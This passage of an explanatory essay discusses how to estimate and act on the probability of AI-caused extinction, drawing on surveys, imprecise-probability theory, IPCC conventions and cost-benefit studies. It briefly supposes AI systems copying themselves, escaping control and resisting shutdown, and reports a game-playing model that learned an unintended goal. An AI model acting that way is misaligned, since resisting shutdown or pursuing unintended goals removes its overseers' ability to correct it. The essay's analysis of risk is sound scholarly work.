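| AI researchers, 2023 | Replied to a survey, as about 15% did | Extinction or similar loss of power, at any time | 5% |
| Audience at Harvard, 2026 | Came to a talk on the danger | The same, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded | About 50% |

The last row comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, in which Kestin and Soares (2026) polled people before and after a talk by Soares about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. The 50% is the median estimate of 89 audience members before the talk, ten times the AI researchers' median on a similar question. Kestin and Soares say the likely reasons for the gap include the self-selected audience, the difference in wording, and more than two years of AI progress. After the talk, the median was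 about 70%. Among those who had heard little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that selection inflates most published estimates. People who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. If so, even the superforecasters' 0.38% is too high. But selection can also lower estimates. Kestin and Soares note that someone who expected AI to end in disaster might choose a different career, which would leave the optimists to answer surveys of AI researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters might have reasons to underestimate the risk, but leave those reasons out because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict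 AI. That may be a fair rule for making policy, but someone who only wants an accurate probability has to consider both biases.

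## Saying how firmly a probability is held

Suppose two people each think an AI agent has a 10% chance of completing a certain kind of task. One has watched 10 attempts and seen one success. The other has watched 1,000 attempts and seen 100. The agent tries again and succeeds. If both go by the share of successes so far, the first person moves to 2/11, or 18%, and the second to 101/1,001, or 10.1%. In general, if a credence *c* rests on evidence worth *n* trials, one more success changes it to

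(*cn* + 1)/(*n* + 1)

Two people can give the same probability when one has more evidence than the other, and a survey would record the same answer from both. The economist John Maynard Keynes described this difference in 1921, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) quotes. New evidence can raise or lower a probability, but either way it gives us "a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion". Keynes called this the weight of the evidence. The philosopher James M. Joyce contrasts it with the balance of the evidence, which is how far the evidence favours one side. Brian Skyrms's related idea of resilience is how little a credence moves when new evidence comes in.

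Existential catastrophes have no past trials to count, so a forecaster has to judge how firmly she holds a probability by asking how much particular news would change it. If the answer is very little, she may know a lot or she may just be stubborn. Decimal places are even weaker evidence of knowledge. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* estimates a risk that its author had put at 3.38% about a year earlier. Some of the rise came from new views about steps in the argument, but the author had also decided that an earlier method of correcting for bias was completely wrong. An estimate that can rise fivefold in a year, partly because of a change of method, isn't precise to two decimal places.

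### Likelihood and confidence side by side

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, reports likelihood and confidence separately. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the rules. Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high", depending on the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and how far experts agree. Likelihood is a probability, and each word for it has a fixed range. "Likely" means at least 66%, and "exceptionally unlikely" means at most 1%.

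Fixed numerical ranges for probability words prevent a common kind of misunderstanding. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, American military planners put its chance of success at about 30% but wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". He took this to mean the odds were good, according to Friedman, Baker and colleagues.

IPCC authors may give a likelihood without stating their confidence only if that confidence is high or very high. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report that and give no probability. They may not write "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. Alexander, by contrast, writes in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* that someone with no knowledge at all should say 50%. He would leave it to listeners to ask how much evidence supports a number, but readers of a government report usually can't ask, so the IPCC's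 rule suits such reports better.

Under the IPCC's rules, extinction caused by AI would probably get "limited evidence, low agreement" and no number. That is honest, but a finance ministry couldn't tell from it whether to plan for one chance in ten or one in a million. Assessing a cause and its effect separately, as Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest, would partly solve this. A panel on AI could give a likelihood for very capable AI by 2100, on which the concerned and sceptical groups of 2023 almost agreed, and use only the verbal terms for what would happen afterwards.

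### Three kinds of confidence

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, argue that "confidence" mixes up three things that matter to decisions in different ways:

- Reliability of the evidence: how far an estimate rests on facts about the case rather than on what the analyst assumed beforehand.
- Range of reasonable opinion: how far apart sensible people's estimates are.
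- Responsiveness to new information: how much the estimate is likely to change with the research that time and money allow.

Two decisions by American presidents show why the last of these should be stated separately. In 2007 analysts were virtually certain that a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria was part of a nuclear weapons programme, but they couldn't find the programme's other parts. The head of the CIA told President Bush that he could offer this judgement only with low confidence. The reactor was years away from producing material for a bomb, so there was time to learn more, and Bush decided not to attack.

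In 2011 President Obama's advisers disagreed about how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the probability at 95%, and the agency's deputy director put it at 60%. The evidence was weaker than at al-Kibar and opinions were further apart. Obama still ordered the raid that spring. By then the CIA had run out of practical ways to learn more, and every week of delay gave the people in the compound another chance to leave.

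Friedman and Zeckhauser then tested whether officials use these distinctions. They gave 223 national security professionals invented cases, such as a plan to rescue hostages who had a 60% or a 75% chance of being in a certain compound. They also randomly varied the three kinds of confidence, and each affected how the officials judged the decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply this scheme to AI catastrophe and rate the forecasts poorly on evidence and range of opinion. They don't rate responsiveness. Few participants in the 2022 tournament changed their minds after four months of argument, so another debate probably wouldn't change many either. New measurements can have more effect. METR's assessment of Anthropic led the AI Futures Project to move its forecast dates earlier, although those dates were for AI capabilities, not catastrophe.

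### A range in place of a single number

Some philosophers would replace the single credence with a range, an approach called imprecise probability. The range comes from a set of credences that are all compatible with the evidence. Adam Elga argues against this approach in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, but he gives an example that shows its appeal. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste, and you have to say how likely it is that the next object will be toothpaste. Elga also quotes Isaac Levi, who thought that in some situations an exact number "would be unwarranted and arbitrary".

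Experiments also give the approach some support. In one, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 others that are blue or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests they think red is more likely. But they would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think blue is more likely. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. A person who gives blue a range from 0 to 2/3 can explain them by saying she prefers bets whose odds she knows. Many decision theorists think this preference is a mistake.

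For AI, the difficulty is in acting on the range. Suppose a government puts the probability of an AI catastrophe between 0.1% and 20%, and counts a catastrophe as a loss of $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output. A safety programme that would remove a tenth of the risk is then worth $10 billion at the bottom of the range and $2 trillion at the top.

| Cost of the programme | Net result if the risk is 0.1% | Net result if it is 20% |
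| --- | --- | --- |
| $5 billion | +$5 billion | +$1,995 billion |
| $100 billion | −$90 billion | +$1,900 billion |
| $3 trillion | −$2,990 billion | −$1,000 billion |

The cheap programme is worth buying at every probability in the range, and the most expensive one is not worth buying at any of them. For programmes priced between these, the government needs a further rule. If it acts only when acting is worthwhile at every probability in the range, it will spend at most $10 billion. If it chooses the option with the better worst case, it will spend up to $2 trillion, 200 times as much, because the worst case for doing nothing is a 20% risk.

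The government could instead spread its belief over the range and take the average, but that gives a single number again. Spreading belief evenly over the percentages gives an average of 10%. Giving each tenfold step equal weight lowers the average to 3.8%, although the risk is then as likely to be below 1.4% as above it. So someone who says "about 4%" may think the true risk is probably much lower.

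### Objections to ranges

Elga objects that ranges permit foolish behaviour. Suppose a person's range for AGI by 2036 is 20% to 80%, and someone offers her two bets in turn. The first wins $15 if AGI doesn't arrive and loses $10 if it does. The second reverses the payoffs. The expected value of each bet runs from −$5 to +$10, so she may decline both, yet taking both would earn her $5 for certain. Elga concluded that no rule for ranges could forbid declining both, but withdrew this after critics produced one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other defenders of ranges reply that declining both is acceptable, and that the rule against it leads to odd choices in other cases.

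New evidence can also make a range wider, which philosophers call dilation. In an example by Roger White, a friend knows whether some claim X is true, and you have no idea. He covers the markings on a fair coin, writes whichever of "X" and "not X" is true on the heads side and the false one on the tails side, and tosses it. It lands showing "X", so it has landed heads if and only if X is true. Your credence in heads was 50%, but it now has to match your range for X, which is 0 to 100%. The same would have happened if "not X" had come up. White thinks this shows that something is wrong with ranges. Defenders answer that each credence in the set has followed Bayes' rule correctly, and that heads now depends on a claim you know nothing about.

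A third problem, called belief inertia, affects only very wide ranges. A range from 0 to 100% stays that wide after any evidence short of proof, because Bayes' rule doesn't change credences of 0 or 100%, and every credence in between is still possible. Bradley (2022) argues in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that a large class of imprecise credences avoids this problem. The government's range, for instance, would move from 0.1–20% to 1–71% after evidence ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't.

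The most practical objection to a range is that both ends need to be justified, instead of one number. Someone who can't say why her credence is 4% rather than 5% is unlikely to know why her range starts at 0.1% rather than 0.01%. Under the strict rule, starting it at 0.01% would cut the government's limit from $10 billion to $1 billion. A range is a good way to report disagreement or thin evidence, but people still have to choose a number or a rule before spending money.

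### Whether the numbers carry information

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the range as much as to the single number. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster has three ways to persuade a sceptic, and that none works for AI catastrophe.

The first is to point to past cases. They accept that this can work even for events that look unique. In 2015, someone forecasting whether Greece would leave the euro could compare it to past failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. But they think extinction caused by AI is much less like anything that has happened.

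The second is to calculate the risk from a theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and data from nuclear tests help to show how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Without the physics, even plenty of data isn't enough. titotal takes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, whose death tolls follow a regular pattern, and extends that pattern to an attack that kills everyone. This gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from a terrorist attack within 50 years, but if the pattern changed very slightly for larger attacks, the chance would be a thousand times smaller. For AI, some researchers have estimated how much computation AGI needs by comparing it with the brain. Even if they are right, their estimates don't help us judge how likely people are to lose control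 of it.

The remaining basis for a probability is the forecaster's own judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". A good track record could be a reason to trust these estimates, but they doubt that skill at other questions carries over, and hardly any record is long enough to test forecasts of tiny risks. They also read the reasons people gave in the 2022 tournament, for example that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster, or that it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. They see nothing wrong with such speculation, but they see no reason to trust it more than anyone else's.

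Hickman replies that governments have to think about many dangers without good reference classes, such as the use of nuclear weapons in the war in Ukraine. It is worth asking how much an attempt to retake Crimea would raise that risk, even if nobody trusts the overall figure. She adds that Narayanan and Kapoor make forecasts too. They write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and she asks by how much. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they again decline to give probabilities but say they are describing the "median outcome". This is also a forecast, since a median has half the probability on either side of it, but it doesn't specify how bad the worse half might be.

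Alexander defends giving a number by arguing that everyone has some relevant knowledge to start from. We know that most technologies don't destroy the world, so anyone's starting figure should be low, and we know that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. He agrees that people should hold probabilities about AI less firmly than those about elections, but thinks a number is still the clearest way to express a loosely held opinion.

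So all of them accept that people can state such a number, but they disagree about whether anyone learns from hearing it. By Bayes' rule, hearing an expert say 10% should raise a listener's estimate only if experts would be less likely to say it in a world where the risk was tiny. In the 2022 tournament, people who gave higher figures for AI also tended to give higher figures for other dangers, but their figures for AI were not related to their short-term accuracy. Those figures may therefore reflect a general outlook at least as much as knowledge of AI.

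Narayanan and Kapoor therefore have a good case against relying on a bare figure for the probability of extinction, though they agree that the case is weaker against forecasts of AI milestones. But if the experts' figures are uninformative, a listener should keep the estimate she had before hearing them. That estimate isn't zero, and it has to be justified separately.

### Knightian uncertainty

Some people would say she shouldn't have an estimate at all. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they can't. Keynes likewise denied that people can put a number on every probability, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* records. AI catastrophe looks like a clear case of Knight's uncertainty.

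But it is hard to act without implying some bound on the probability. Suppose a minister refuses to name a probability and also rejects the $5 billion programme in the example above. If she accepts the other figures, she is acting as if the risk were below 0.05%. She may have another reason to reject the programme, such as doubting that it would work, but "nobody can know the probability" isn't a reason to reject it, because it counts equally against approving it.

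Someone who is deeply uncertain can give a wide range instead of a single probability. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the catastrophe happens, ignoring the difficulty of collecting. Someone with a single credence of 4% should buy the ticket below $4 and sell it above $4. Someone with a range of 0.1% to 20% can buy it below 10 cents, sell it above $20, and decline to trade at any price in between. The range fairly represents deep uncertainty, and it still excludes probabilities below 0.1% or above 20%.

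A person who claims to know nothing about a risk, and gives it a range of 0 to 100%, faces belief inertia, which means that no warning sign should ever change her range. Most people who say the risk is unknowable would be alarmed if an AI system escaped its developers' control and resisted attempts to shut it down, so their real range must be narrower.

Being humble about a probability is also no reason to make it high. In a hypothetical from titotal, Ed, who knows nothing about supervolcanoes, is asked how likely a giant eruption at Yellowstone is in the next 50 years. He says 5%, because 1% would sound overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, roughly 700 times lower.

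### Expecting to become more worried

A forecaster can test her credence by asking what she expects to believe later. If she follows Bayes' rule, her credence today equals the average of her possible future credences, each weighted by its probability. Suppose she puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1%. She also thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will be running most AI research by 2029, and that seeing this would raise her estimate to 10%. Then her estimate today should be at least 0.60 × 10% = 6%. She should either raise her estimate now or decide that the news wouldn't justify 10%.

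The same reasoning limits how far people can expect their own estimates to rise. Since a credence can't fall below zero, the chance that it will ever double is at most 50%, and the chance that it will ever grow tenfold is at most 10%. Someone whose credence is one in a million should put the chance of it ever reaching 1% at no more than 1 in 10,000.

Carlsmith found this kind of mistake in his own work. His 2021 estimate of 5% included a 65% chance that people would build the powerful systems that worried him. If they did, the risk would be 5/65, or about 8%. He was in effect predicting that, faced with machines better than people at science and strategy, he would feel 92% sure that there would be no catastrophe. He realised he would be much more frightened than that, which was one reason he soon more than doubled his estimate.

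A person can reasonably expect to become more worried as AGI gets closer. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2036 and would bring a 6% risk of catastrophe. Her estimate of the overall risk is 3%. That estimate will rise towards 6% as AGI gets closer, or fall to zero if AGI doesn't arrive by then. She considers these outcomes equally likely, and they average 3%, so her current estimate needs no correction.

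Someone estimating the risk from AI also has to decide which of her future feelings to trust. A nervous flyer knows that she will think a crash more likely once she is on board, and that this is no reason to change her estimate at home. On AI, Carlsmith gives more weight to what he will feel in the future, because he will have seen more by then. He argues that pessimists' estimates should also match what they expect to believe later. Someone who is 99.99% sure of disaster, for example, should expect less than a 1% chance of ever falling to 99%. If a person finds that her old number was wrong, she should drop it rather than move slowly to look consistent.

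### A model statement

Here is how an invented forecaster might state her view in December 2026.

- Claim: by the end of 2100, AI causes human extinction or permanently takes power from humanity. She assumes that governments respond to warning signs about as well as they do now.
- Credence: 4%.
- Range: 0.1% to 20%. She thinks well-informed people could defend any figure in it.
- Basis: a 90% chance of AGI by 2100, multiplied by a 4.5% chance of catastrophe if it arrives. Measured progress and expert forecasts support the first number. The second rests on theoretical arguments about which experts disagree, so she labels it "limited evidence, low agreement".
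- What would change it: she gives a 20% chance that by the end of 2030 METR or a similar group will find that AI can copy itself and avoid being shut down. If that happens she will move to 10%, and if it doesn't she will move to 2.5%.

Anyone can check that the last line fits the credence, since 0.20 × 10% + 0.80 × 2.5% = 4%.

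## From a one percent risk to a reason for action

If a forecaster puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 4%, what people should do about it still depends on the downsides of the possible responses and how much of the risk they would remove. The philosopher Richard Chappell thinks a much lower probability justifies some response, and in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* (2026) he tries to show this with as few assumptions as he can.

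### Chappell's argument

The argument has four premises.

1. It is only a matter of time before people build artificial superintelligence (ASI), and nobody can be confident that it is more than a decade away. A reasonable person should give it at least a 1% chance of arriving within five years.
2. The stakes are so high that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it.
3. Even if AI improves without sudden jumps, humanity could gradually lose its power over the future.
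4. People should not neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or disempowerment. Such risks call for urgent investigation and for spending on precautions. A 1% chance of building, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive is enough to count as one.

Chappell concludes that AI risk calls for urgent investigation and precautions.

The first three premises are empirical, and the fourth is about how to make decisions. When other philosophers dismiss AI risk, Chappell often can't tell which kind of premise they reject. Someone who puts the chance of ASI this decade at one in a million rejects the first premise, while someone who accepts the 1% risk and would still do nothing rejects the fourth. More evidence about AI won't change the second person's mind.

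The first premise has become fairly easy to defend. The AI Futures Project forecasts a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, and even one-twentieth of that would be above 1%.

The second premise is vague about how likely extinction is. Someone who can't be confident of survival might put the chance of extinction at 50%, or at 2%. The 1% in the argument is the chance of facing the danger. The chance of extinction is some fraction of that 1%, and Chappell doesn't state what fraction.

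He also leaves open what the response should be, because he is only answering people who think AI safety isn't worth discussing at all. A small research grant and an international ban would both fit his conclusion, and choosing between them requires more numbers.

### What a reduction in risk is worth

Suppose ASI has a 1% chance of arriving within a decade, and a 10% chance of causing human extinction if it does. The risk of extinction is then 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.1%. With 8 billion people alive, that comes to 8 million expected deaths. This figure is an average over a 0.1% chance that everybody dies and a 99.9% chance that nobody does.

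No realistic programme would save all 8 million, because none would remove the whole risk. A programme that removed a hundredth of it would lower the chance of extinction from 0.1% to 0.099% and save 80,000 expected lives. The case for spending depends on how much the money reduces the risk, so a larger risk doesn't always make a better case. If the risk were 10% but a programme removed only a hundred-thousandth of it, it would save 8,000 expected lives, a tenth as many.

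If the first programme costs $10 billion, each expected life saved costs $125,000. American regulators routinely approve rules that cost far more per life saved. But a charity that could spend the same $10 billion saving lives at $5,000 each would save 2 million people. So the estimate can justify a government programme without showing that it is a donor's best option.

### Studies that count only people now alive

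Government economists put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death.

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* applies this method to disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. Combining Toby Ord's estimates for nuclear war (5%), engineered pandemics (3%) and AI (10%) over the next hundred years, they calculate that an American alive today has about a 1% chance of dying in such a disaster in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

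Shulman and Thornley propose measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume that these would lower the chance of a disaster by at least 0.1 percentage points. That reduction would save an expected 181,500 American lives. At $7 million each, the lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then suppose that the government pays at once and the whole benefit arrives ten years later. Discounting the benefit by 7% a year leaves $646 billion. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the benefits exceed the cost even without counting anyone born later.

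Most of the money would go towards preventing pandemics, though, and AI would get at most $10 billion. The result also depends heavily on the assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk. To defend it, Shulman and Thornley imagine a huge collection of worlds that fit everything we know about ours, and claim that the measures would prevent a disaster in at least one in 1,000 of them. They consider this conservative and think 0.5 points is a better estimate. The size of the reduction is still a judgement, and if the true figure is below 0.06 points, the measures fail the test.

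Their method can also be applied to the hypothetical $10 billion programme that removes a hundredth of a 0.1% risk. The programme would save 3,300 expected American lives, worth about $12 billion after the same discounting. This is slightly more than the programme's cost, so the United States could justify paying for all of it for the sake of its own citizens.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) considers AI alone and gets much larger numbers. Jones starts from Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, a person should be willing to pay $100,000, more than a year's GDP per head, to avoid a 1% risk of death.

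In Jones's baseline case, AI brings a 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending can at most halve that risk, and spending the equivalent of one year's GDP would lower it to 0.75%. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones also ran the model ten million times with inputs drawn at random, including a risk anywhere between 0 and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, but in a third of the runs it was zero.

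A rough formula shows when spending pays at all:

*ξ* × *T* × *W* > 1

Here *ξ* is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, *T* is the number of years, and *W* is what people would pay to remove all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the left side falls to 0.3, and the best policy is to spend nothing.

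This seems to contradict the $12 billion that Shulman and Thornley's method gives for the same 0.1% risk. The results differ mainly because the two calculations make different assumptions about what the first few billion dollars achieve. In Jones's model, the first $10 billion of American spending would remove only about one part in 4,000 of the removable risk, while the invented programme removes one part in 50. A 0.1% risk is therefore enough to justify the research if useful work is still cheap, but not if reducing the risk costs as much as it does in Jones's model.

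*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) points out that Jones also assumes a superintelligence with the wrong goals would harm people, without considering whether it would have reasons to help them. A reader who thinks it might have such reasons can use a lower risk in the same formula.

### Whether the money would do anything

One reader of Chappell's essay argued that his conclusion fails even if ASI has a 1% chance of arriving within a decade. Many effective altruists judge a cause by its importance, its neglectedness (how few resources it already gets) and its tractability (how much further work would help). The reader thought AI risk failed the last two tests, because AI companies, universities and some governments already take it seriously, and because nobody can study how to make AGI safe before it exists, or know what to regulate short of banning all AI research. Chappell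 replied that he didn't know enough about safety research to comment.

The objection exposes a gap in his argument, because the size of a risk doesn't indicate how much of it money can remove, but it is less convincing as a reason to do nothing.

The published figures on neglect are old. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, cite estimates that $50 million was spent on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020 and that 400 people worked in 2022 on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The number of people has surely risen since, as Growiec and Prettner say, but so has the number working to make AI more capable. A funder also needs to know what the next $10 billion would achieve, and neglect is only a clue to that, since crowded fields tend to have fewer cheap projects left.

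As for tractability, researchers can already study some of the feared failures in existing systems. Shulman and Thornley describe a model that learned to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the stage. When researchers moved the coin, the model still went to the right-hand end, so it had learned a different goal from the one they intended. Lessons from such systems may not carry over to ASI.

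A sceptic can include her doubt about safety research in the calculation. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the research achieves nothing and a 10% chance that it removes a tenth of the risk. On average, it would then remove a hundredth of the risk, the same as the invented programme. So a person can think that safety research will probably fail and still have a reason to fund it. The expected number of lives saved would fall from 80,000 to near zero only if she were almost certain that the research would fail.

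### What precaution costs

Slowing AI down also delays its benefits, which could be very large for people now alive. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching ASI to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He supposes that people have 40 years left on average without ASI. With it, medicine might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching ASI has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

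(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

and this is true for any *x* below 97%. If ASI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% is the risk at which the average number of years of life breaks even, and it would make a terrible rule for decisions. Under that rule, it would be acceptable to kill 96% of people at once if the rest each got 1,400 years. Bostrom then accounts for discounting, quality of life and progress in safety research. In most of these versions, the best choice is to launch at once or wait a few years. Long delays make sense only when the risk starts out very high and safety research is slow.

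A simple calculation shows why low estimates of the risk count against delay. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of humanity. If a successful ASI would immediately end all those deaths, delaying it by a year would save lives on balance only if the delay lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. If ASI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, the extra year of safety work must remove about 8% of that risk. If the chance is 0.5%, a year's delay isn't worth it even if it removes all the risk. However, the assumption that ASI would end all deaths is extremely generous. If it would prevent only a tenth of them, the year needs to remove only a tenth as much risk.

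Precautions can also increase the risk. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, and Jones mentions work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggesting that faster growth might get humanity through a dangerous period sooner. A government should therefore judge a precaution by its expected net effect. If a restriction has a 60% chance of lowering the risk from 10% to 8% and a 40% chance of raising it to 12%, the expected risk is 9.6%, which is only a fifth of the reduction its supporters hoped for. The chance of increasing the risk is a serious problem for pauses and bans, but much less of one for research, which hardly delays anything.

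### Whether governments may act on such numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor would object even if the calculation favoured action. They argue that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who acts on a forecast must be able to explain it to the public, and the forecaster must supply that explanation. This matters especially when a policy burdens some people more than others. A ban on releasing AI models openly, for example, would burden the people and companies who benefit from open models. Their objection applies only to public policy. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers.

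The economist Tyler Cowen has a similar worry. He thinks people who fear AI are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over an uncertain risk, according to the summary of an interview in Cowen (2023), *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*.

Shulman and Thornley share part of this concern. They reject government policies based on the vast number of people who might live in the future, because such policies would demand sacrifices that most voters would refuse. They start instead from what citizens already pay to reduce their risk of dying, as road safety rules do. Citizens then don't have to accept an unusual moral theory, but they still have to accept an estimate of the risk, which Narayanan and Kapoor dispute.

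A better reply is that letting companies go ahead also needs a justification. AI developers may be exposing everyone to a risk, and many of the people exposed reasonably reject the claim that it is negligible. Growiec and Prettner worry that a few executives and political leaders with an unusually high tolerance for risk will make the decision for everyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor's principle protects developers from restrictions based on guesses, and it is hard to see why it wouldn't also protect the public from dangers that officials allow because of other guesses.

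The objection is strongest against a ban that is justified only if one contested estimate of the risk is right. It is weak against a cheap programme that is worth funding whether the risk is 0.1% or 20%, because people can support the programme without agreeing on the risk. Funding research uses tax money, but it also doesn't forbid anyone from doing anything.

### Going ahead under radical uncertainty

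Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, argues for going ahead without estimating the risk. In his view, nobody today can foresee the effects of AI, just as people who saw the first printing presses could not have guessed where they would lead. He recommends "radical agnosticism", in which every specific scenario, including extinction, is fairly unlikely. He adds that destruction is much easier to describe than a world that keeps working, so people who keep arguing about the future tend to talk themselves into pessimism.

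In his reply, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), Scott Alexander accuses Cowen of reasoning from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it'll be fine". Alexander imagines that astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody could predict what it would do, but few people would conclude there was nothing to worry about.

Alexander considers three ways to rescue Cowen's argument. The first is to use a base rate: there have been perhaps a hundred major inventions since farming began, and none of them killed everyone. But someone else could count the dozen or so times that a more intelligent human species appeared and, on his account, wiped out its predecessor, and get a base rate near 100%. The second is to list a hundred possible futures and give extinction 1%. This is the principle of indifference again, and anyone can lower the number by lengthening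 the list. The third is to treat the probability of a danger as zero until someone proves the danger exists. Alexander recalls doctors who said early in the Covid-19 pandemic that there was "no evidence" of the virus spreading between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, and he wanted to know what number Cowen meant by a "distant possibility". The phrase could mean 1% or 10%, which justify very different budgets.

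These criticisms are good, but Alexander didn't answer the other half of Cowen's essay. Cowen thinks that the present calm is ending whatever Americans decide about AI, that waiting could leave China in the lead, and that no international agreement is likely. The choice is then between two uncertain futures, and he is right that uncertainty about one is no reason to prefer the other. But to conclude that "we should take the plunge", Cowen has to judge that going ahead will probably turn out better than holding back, which is the kind of forecast he thinks nobody can make.

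Cowen's position is also closer to Chappell's than it first appears. He supports constructive work on alignment and has funded some of it, and Chappell's argument alone doesn't require more than that.

### The precautionary principle

Some people hope to avoid estimating probabilities by adopting a precautionary principle. In its strictest form, the principle forbids an action until someone shows that it is safe. The writer Nassim Taleb and four colleagues defended a narrower version in a 2014 paper on genetically modified crops. Their version applies only to ruin, by which they mean irreversible harm that could spread through a whole system. They argued that even a small risk of ruin is unacceptable if people keep taking it. Someone who takes a 1% risk of ruin every year has only a 37% chance of lasting a century. Taleb and his colleagues therefore put the burden of proof on whoever wants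 to take the risk. They applied the principle to genetically modified crops but not to nuclear power, because they considered the harm from a reactor accident to be local.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues later debated Taleb about the value of forecasting tournaments. They asked how he could justify such extreme caution about rare disasters without tacitly judging how probable those disasters are. Almost any action could conceivably lead to ruin, so a supporter of the principle has to decide which paths to ruin are plausible enough to count. If she would forbid ASI but allow a new vaccine, she must think ASI is more likely to lead to ruin, which means she is using a probability threshold even if she never states it.

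The principle also has trouble with ASI because refusing to build it might end in ruin too. Bostrom points out that humanity already faces other existential risks, which may grow as other technologies advance, and that ASI could help reduce them. If the principle forbids both building ASI and refusing to build it, it can't guide the decision. A supporter can argue that one danger is much more remote than the other, but that means comparing probabilities.

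Taleb's point about repetition is still useful. A government that will face a series of dangerous technologies should consider their risks together, because even if each risk looks acceptable on its own, the chance of surviving them all may be poor.

### Which responses need which probability

The probability needed to justify a response depends on how much the response costs and how much risk it removes. The costs and effects in the table below are invented. The last column uses Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions: only American lives count, each is worth $7 million, and the benefit comes ten years after the spending. Under these assumptions, removing a 1% risk of extinction is worth about $12 trillion.

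| Response | Cost over ten years | Share of the risk it removes | Lowest risk of extinction this decade that justifies it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investigating the problem | $100 million | 1/1,000 | 0.009% |
| A large safety research programme | $10 billion | 1/100 | 0.09% |
| Compulsory testing and emergency plans | $100 billion | 1/20 | 0.2% |
| Slowing development | $2 trillion | 1/5 | 0.9% |
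| Halting development | $20 trillion | 1/2 | 3.4% |

Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% should pay for only the first two. If other countries shared the costs, all the thresholds would fall. If a halt cost $100 trillion instead of $20 trillion, the risk would have to be at least 17% to justify it.

People disagree most about the last row, because what a halt would give up depends on how good life with ASI would be. Growiec and Prettner calculate the highest risk of immediate extinction that a well-meaning planner should accept in exchange for an AI-run economy that grows by 30% a year, discounting the future at 3% a year. In the case they consider realistic, extra wealth adds less and less to well-being, which can never rise above a ceiling, and the limit is 0.28%. If each doubling of wealth instead adds the same amount to well-being, the limit is 45%. Bostrom's 97% comes from a different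 benefit, much longer lives. Two people could therefore agree that ASI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and still disagree about whether to build it.

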